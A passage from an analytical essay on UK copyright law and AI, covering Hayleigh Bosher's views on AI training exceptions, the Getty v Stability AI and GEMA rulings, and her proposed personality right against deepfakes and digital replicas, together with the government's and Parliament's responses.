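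Others focused on the research exception. Google and Microsoft said that it no longer suits AI development, because universities and companies work together and often hope to sell the results. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, said the exception's narrow scope makes research and development in the UK "risky". It proposed allowing all research and development until a product reaches the market, when duties to license works and disclose their use would begin. CREATe disagrees with Bosher about what the law should be, but its proposal to widen section 29A implies that the section does not already cover commercial development.

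The News Media Association replied that CREATe's plan would let companies train on protected works without consent at the point when rightsholders have the most bargaining power. It also thought "market entry" was too vague to enforce. The committee was not persuaded that widening the exception was necessary or desirable.

Bosher said in 2023 that there was no evidence of copyright holding back innovation. Technology companies have since offered such evidence. Meta cited a study by Europe Economics and the CCIA, which estimated that the UK would attract $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with an exception for commercial text and data mining, and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. Antony Walker of the trade body techUK, who appeared with Sinclair before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December 2025, rated copyright as about as big a barrier as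 energy prices and access to capital (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

The CCIA has an interest in the result, and the study did not estimate the cost to the creative industries. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre found little evidence that copyright is the main reason AI companies base their operations abroad. Bosher's claim that there was no evidence is now too strong, but nobody has shown that copyright is the main obstacle.

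The committee agreed with Bosher on most of this. It rejected the learning analogy and recommended that the government rule out an exception with an opt-out. It was more cautious than she was about the current law, saying that large-scale copying for training "may" be reproduction and that interpretation was for the courts. No UK court had yet ruled on whether training without a licence infringes the reproduction right.

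### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts. Getty said Stability had trained the model on its photographs without permission. By the end of the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

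In 2023 Lord Foster asked Bosher which country's law applies when a company builds a model in the United States and adapts it in Britain. She answered that claimants can generally sue where the harm occurs, and agreed to write to the committee with more detail. Getty's difficulty shows that her short answer was incomplete, because the UK reproduction right covers only copying in the UK, even if copying elsewhere causes a loss of income in the UK.

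Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies (for example, by importing them) rather than making them. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloadable model can be one, but that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not contain copies of Getty's images. She also found some trade mark infringement by Stability.

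Bosher's *Two AI copyright cases, two very different outcomes* (2025) explained the judgment to general readers. She thought the judge had sensibly applied an old law to new technology by interpreting "articles" to include intangible ones, and she compared secondary infringement to importing counterfeit DVDs. The comparison explains the rule but does not help Getty much, because a counterfeit DVD contains the film, while the judge found that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of the photographs.

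More seriously, Bosher wrote in the article that the German court had decided, "like the UK court", that training on copyrighted content requires a licence. The English court did not decide that. When the judge later gave Getty permission to appeal, she had the order record that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright claim and that the court had not ruled on it, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Bosher was right that the training had involved copying Getty's images without permission. Her view that the same conduct in Britain would infringe copyright is a reasonable reading of the CDPA, but the court did not find this.

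She also wrote that both courts had held developers, rather than users, liable for any infringement in a model's outputs. Getty had dropped its copyright claim about outputs too, so the English court did not decide who is liable when outputs infringe copyright.

### *GEMA v OpenAI*

GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, sued OpenAI over song lyrics in ChatGPT. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled in GEMA's favour. Bosher explained that the court treated the model as embodying the lyrics because the model had trained on them and could reproduce them. The court considered the technical method of storage irrelevant.

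The two judgments fit the distinction in her first book. The English judge took something like the external perspective by asking what was inside the model, while the German court looked at what a user could get out of it. But the cases also differed in their facts and law. GEMA could show that ChatGPT produced lyrics, whereas Getty had to prove that the model itself was an infringing copy.

Bosher's summary is also too broad for the German case. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the Munich ruling concerned lyrics memorised in the model and reproduced in its output. EU law permits commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, so a German court could not simply hold that all training needs a licence.

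### The appeals and government policy

Getty argues on appeal that an "infringing copy" need not contain a copy of the work. Under the CDPA, the term includes an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, so Getty can argue that the way Stability made the model is enough. The judge allowed the appeal because the point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software, Tobitt (2025) reported. The case reached the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, when Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed it. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Even if Getty wins, the appeal will not directly decide whether training in the UK needs a licence.

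OpenAI's case was also under appeal when the Lords reported in March 2026. The Munich court has since ruled for GEMA again, this time against the American music generator Suno. It compared a model to an MP3 file, which compresses a song and loses some detail, and held that memorising songs in a model counts as copying them. It also ruled on the training, even though that took place in the United States. After analysing American "fair use" law, it found that Suno had infringed copyright by taking songs from YouTube in breach of download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). This ruling supports Bosher's position more directly than either of the judgments she wrote about, though it does not bind English courts.

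The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* and an economic impact assessment on 18 March 2026, and replied to the Lords in May, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). It confirmed that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, which Bosher had criticised since 2023, and said it would develop "best practice" on disclosing training sources. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, welcomed the change but wanted a legal duty of transparency for large developers, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*. She also urged ministers to rule out a new exception for commercial research. Such an exception would weaken the non-commercial limit that Bosher relies on in her argument about section 29A.

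## Voice and likeness: her case for a personality right

A personality right lets people control the use of their name, image, voice or likeness. UK law has no single right of this kind. Bosher came to the subject through her research on social media and at first proposed a different remedy.

### "Forced Faming"

In the 2023 article *Forced Faming*, Bosher coined the title phrase to describe recording or livestreaming people without their consent and publishing the result. For example, in July 2022 a stranger filmed Lilly Simon on the New York subway and posted the video on TikTok. It zoomed in on bumps on her skin, which come from a genetic condition, and implied that they were symptoms of mpox. Simon didn't know about the video until her sister came across it days later.

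Bosher found that UK law would do little for someone in this position. People cannot usually expect privacy on public transport, and the copyright in a video normally belongs to whoever filmed it. Defamation requires a false statement, so real footage rarely qualifies. A false caption might, but the victim would still have to prove serious harm to their reputation.

She wanted the law to recognise forced faming as unlawful. She also wanted platforms to ban it in their terms, make it easier for victims to have videos taken down, and prompt users to ask permission before uploading. She did not yet propose a property right in a person's image.

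The proposal needed clearer limits. Bosher accepted that newspapers may publish private material in the public interest, but thought this defence should not cover forced-fame content on social media. Bystanders who film police misconduct often post the footage there, and a ban without a public interest defence could make that unlawful.

### Deepfakes, digital replicas and digital twins

After writing about real footage, Bosher addressed imitations in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, an open-access article published on 18 March 2026. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI generates to imitate a real person. Bosher uses the term interchangeably with "digital replica", which is more neutral. A human digital twin is a model or database of current and past information about someone, which may include their health, mood and behaviour.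 The company Eightfold AI advertises digital twins of employees that draw on their emails, messages and project files.

The communications regulator Ofcom had already identified fraud and demeaning content as harms of deepfakes. Bosher discusses both and adds a third, the displacement of creative workers:

- **Disinformation and fraud:** a deepfake scam persuaded the chief executive of a UK-based energy company to transfer €220,000.
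- **Demeaning content:** an industry report from 2023 found that 98% of deepfakes online were pornographic and that 99% of those targeted women.
- **Displacement:** in a survey by the performers' union Equity, 65% of performers and 93% of audio artists thought AI threatened their work. This measures what they fear rather than the jobs they have lost, though Bosher also cites films and games that replaced voice actors with replicas.

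Criminal law already covers much of the second harm. In 2023 Parliament passed a law against sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and a further offence of creating them came into force in February 2026. Bosher objects that it is still legal to possess such images, and that the law does not cover other kinds of humiliation, such as an image that removes a Muslim woman's headscarf. She considers the two-year maximum sentence too weak and contrasts it with the ten-year maximum for online copyright infringement. That is a poor benchmark, because she called the ten-year maximum unjustified when Parliament introduced it.

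A personality right would let victims sue without waiting for the police or prosecutors. However, Bosher suggests that few victims sue for defamation because suing is expensive and most deepfakes are anonymous. Both problems would also affect claims under the right she proposes.

### An AI song in a singer's voice

Suppose someone builds a voice model from a living singer's recordings, uses it to perform a new song, and uploads the result without permission. Bosher mentions a real song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd this way. Five areas of existing UK law might help the singer.

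Copyright does not protect a voice. A new song generated by an AI model in a singer's voice copies no earlier composition, and a recording that merely sounds like the singer does not copy the singer's records. Whoever built the model may have infringed copyright by copying those records, but the claim would usually belong to the record label and would cover only copying done in the UK.

Performers' rights let singers stop people from recording their live performances or copying those recordings without permission. They do not cover a new song that only imitates a singer's voice, because the singer never performed it. Bosher cites the legal scholar Mathilde Pavis, who believes that deepfake systems fall outside performers' rights because they do not copy recordings. This is hard to reconcile with Bosher's own view that AI training involves copying. A developer who downloads a record to train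 a voice model also copies the recorded performance, so the singer may have a claim over the training, unless the label now holds the right.

The singer's best claim may be passing off, which stops traders from presenting goods or services as someone else's or as approved by them. The claimant must show goodwill (a reputation that attracts customers), a misrepresentation and damage. Rihanna won such a case against Topshop over a T-shirt with her face on it, because shoppers were likely to think she had approved it. The court still said that English law has no image right.

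A famous singer could probably use the law of passing off to stop a fake released as a genuine track. An unknown singer would struggle to prove goodwill, and the uploader could avoid misleading anyone by labelling the song as AI-generated. The UK government plans to develop best practice on such labels with industry. The labels would inform listeners but also make passing off harder to prove.

A claim for misuse of private information requires a reasonable expectation of privacy, which singers do not have in their voice on published records. The claim could succeed if the model used private material, such as stolen voice messages.

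Data protection law may be more useful. Recordings of an identifiable singer are personal data, so the singer could ask the developer to erase them or stop using them, even if the song deceived nobody. But the developer may have a lawful ground for using them without consent, and the stricter rules on biometric data apply only when someone uses the data to identify a person. The law also provides no licence fee and no protection after death. Bosher discusses it mainly in relation to digital twins at work and concludes that it is unlikely to help most victims of deepfakes. She may underestimate it in this case, because the singer would not need to be famous or own the recordings to rely on it.

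### The right she proposes

Bosher proposes adding a personality right to the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. It would cover everyone's voice, image, name and likeness, whether or not the use was commercial. People would have it automatically, unlike in Guernsey, where they must register their image rights. The right would belong to the person, not their employer, they could not waive it, and it would last for 70 years after their death. A singer could use it against an AI song that used their voice, even if the song was clearly labelled as AI-generated and the singer was unknown.

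She takes the 70-year term from copyright in original works. She reasons that a work is original if it carries its author's personal touch, and that a persona must also have a personal touch to differ from anyone else's. But copyright gives people an incentive to create works, and they need no incentive to have a likeness. Performers' rights, which last for 50 years, are arguably a closer comparison. Bosher also does not explain who would exercise the right after a person's death.

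To protect free expression, Bosher would allow uses such as criticism, review, quotation and news reporting. She suggests that the UK could also follow a Danish bill that exempts caricature, satire, parody and pastiche unless they spread seriously harmful misinformation. That bill applies only to realistic, digitally generated imitations. Bosher wants a right that does not depend on technology, so it could also affect human impressionists, tribute acts and actors in biographical films, and would need broader exceptions than those in the Danish bill.

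The right she proposes may be too narrow in another respect. A digital twin that copies how an employee makes decisions, without using their name, face or voice, might not count as a "likeness", even though she gives such twins as one of her reasons for reform.

Equity and a cross-party group of MPs and peers on music had called for a right of this kind before Bosher did, and McDonagh, Perot and Porangaba (2025) had discussed the question in *Should we introduce a new right against AI replicas?*. Her article adds a survey of the UK remedies and a more specific proposal.

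### Objections

Some critics do not think likeness belongs in intellectual property law. The copyright scholar Alina Trapova told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that protection from deepfakes should not become "another stream of revenue" and deserves its own legislation. Bosher argues for using the CDPA because copyright already balances owners' rights against exceptions. She also points out that platforms' existing procedures for removing material that infringes intellectual property do not currently cover deepfakes.

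These practical advantages do not show that a likeness should be property. Copyright is a natural model for a singer who wants to license a voice, but it suits victims of sexual deepfakes less well, because they want to remove the images, not license them. Bosher's own figures suggest that these victims are by far the largest group.

Privacy or data protection law could develop instead of a personality right. Bosher cites the legal scholar Ronan Deazley, who thinks an action for breach of confidence could stop the publication of images taken covertly in public. He says confidence should protect people from harm and not serve property interests. Bosher answers that the scale of the harm and the speed of the technology may justify a property interest in one's image. Her answer supports stronger protection, but not a property right in particular.

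In September 2026, the MP Chi Onwurah proposed a different protection, a bill to ban creating digital twins, including deepfakes, without the person's explicit consent. In her briefing, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, she said the bill would use the existing data protection definition of consent and make exemptions for purposes such as educational research and for people who have died. Her definition of a twin includes a person's knowledge, behaviour and values, so the bill could cover workplace twins, which Bosher's proposed right might not. But Onwurah planned to introduce it as a Ten Minute Rule Bill, and few of those become law.

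Requiring consent does not fully protect employees, who may feel unable to refuse an employer. Bosher raises this problem with existing data protection law, and it would also apply to Onwurah's bill.

Performers could also lose control of a personality right by contract, because record labels and studios have more bargaining power than most performers and could demand the right as a condition of work. Bosher replies that the right would be unwaivable and that the law could require payment whenever someone transferred it. She had supported a similar guarantee for musicians in the streaming inquiry.

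That would guarantee payment but not control, because a singer who had transferred the right might be unable to stop a label from releasing new songs in their voice. The British Equity Collecting Society, which represents audiovisual performers, proposed a stricter rule to the Lords, under which people could license their replica rights but never assign them. But a long exclusive licence could have much the same effect as an assignment, so Parliament would also need to limit how long such licences last.

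OpenAI said that existing UK laws can deal with unauthorised replicas, though targeted legislation could fill any gaps. Google argued that a personality right would threaten free expression, and that making developers liable would discourage them from building creative tools. Bosher replied that developers must answer for harmful products and gave the example of apps that "undress" people in photographs. Her answer does not settle whether the developer of a general music generator should be liable when one user misuses it.

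### Parliament and the government

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on 6 March 2026, before Bosher's article came out, and relied on her written evidence. It cited her for the rule that copyright does not protect general ideas or style. It also used her point that victims of deepfakes often cannot sue for copyright infringement because a photographer or producer owns the rights. It drew on her account of American law for the criticism that state publicity rights tend to focus on celebrities and advertising.

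The committee concluded that creators and performers lack an adequate way to challenge AI outputs that imitate their style, voice or persona. It recommended protection against unauthorised digital replicas and "in the style of" uses, with safeguards for free expression. The committee focused on creators and performers and on commercial exploitation, whereas Bosher's proposal would protect everyone and also cover non-commercial uses.

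The committee went further than Bosher on style, though, which her proposed right does not mention. Her right would probably not apply if an AI system wrote a song in a singer's style but used a different voice. Andres Guadamuz warned the committee that protecting style through copyright could create monopolies over artistic techniques, and the committee did not explain how a new law would avoid this. Bosher's narrower right fits better with her view in the Sheeran case that musicians must be free to use common musical elements.

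In its report of 18 March, the UK government accepted that existing law does not cover every replica made without consent. It found some support for stronger protection but no agreement on what form it should take or who should have it. It promised to explore several options, including a digital replica or personality right. According to Mondaq, the government planned a further consultation for the summer. *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that on 1 September the government was still promising to hold one.

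Equity increased the pressure on 30 November with an open letter to the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy. The signatories, who included Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, asked for personality rights for performers, politicians and the public, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Equity said more than 5,000 of its members had signed. The letter's claim that there are currently "no protections in place" is an overstatement, because passing off and the offences covering sexual deepfakes already apply to some replicas.

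Bosher made her case to musicians in *Beyond Copyright*, an article for the Musicians' Union. Days after Equity's letter, she launched a public petition for a new personality right, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026). Parliament's petitions site already had a petition from Peter Caulfield, *Strengthen copyright laws on our voices*, which opened in July and had gathered 583 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response.
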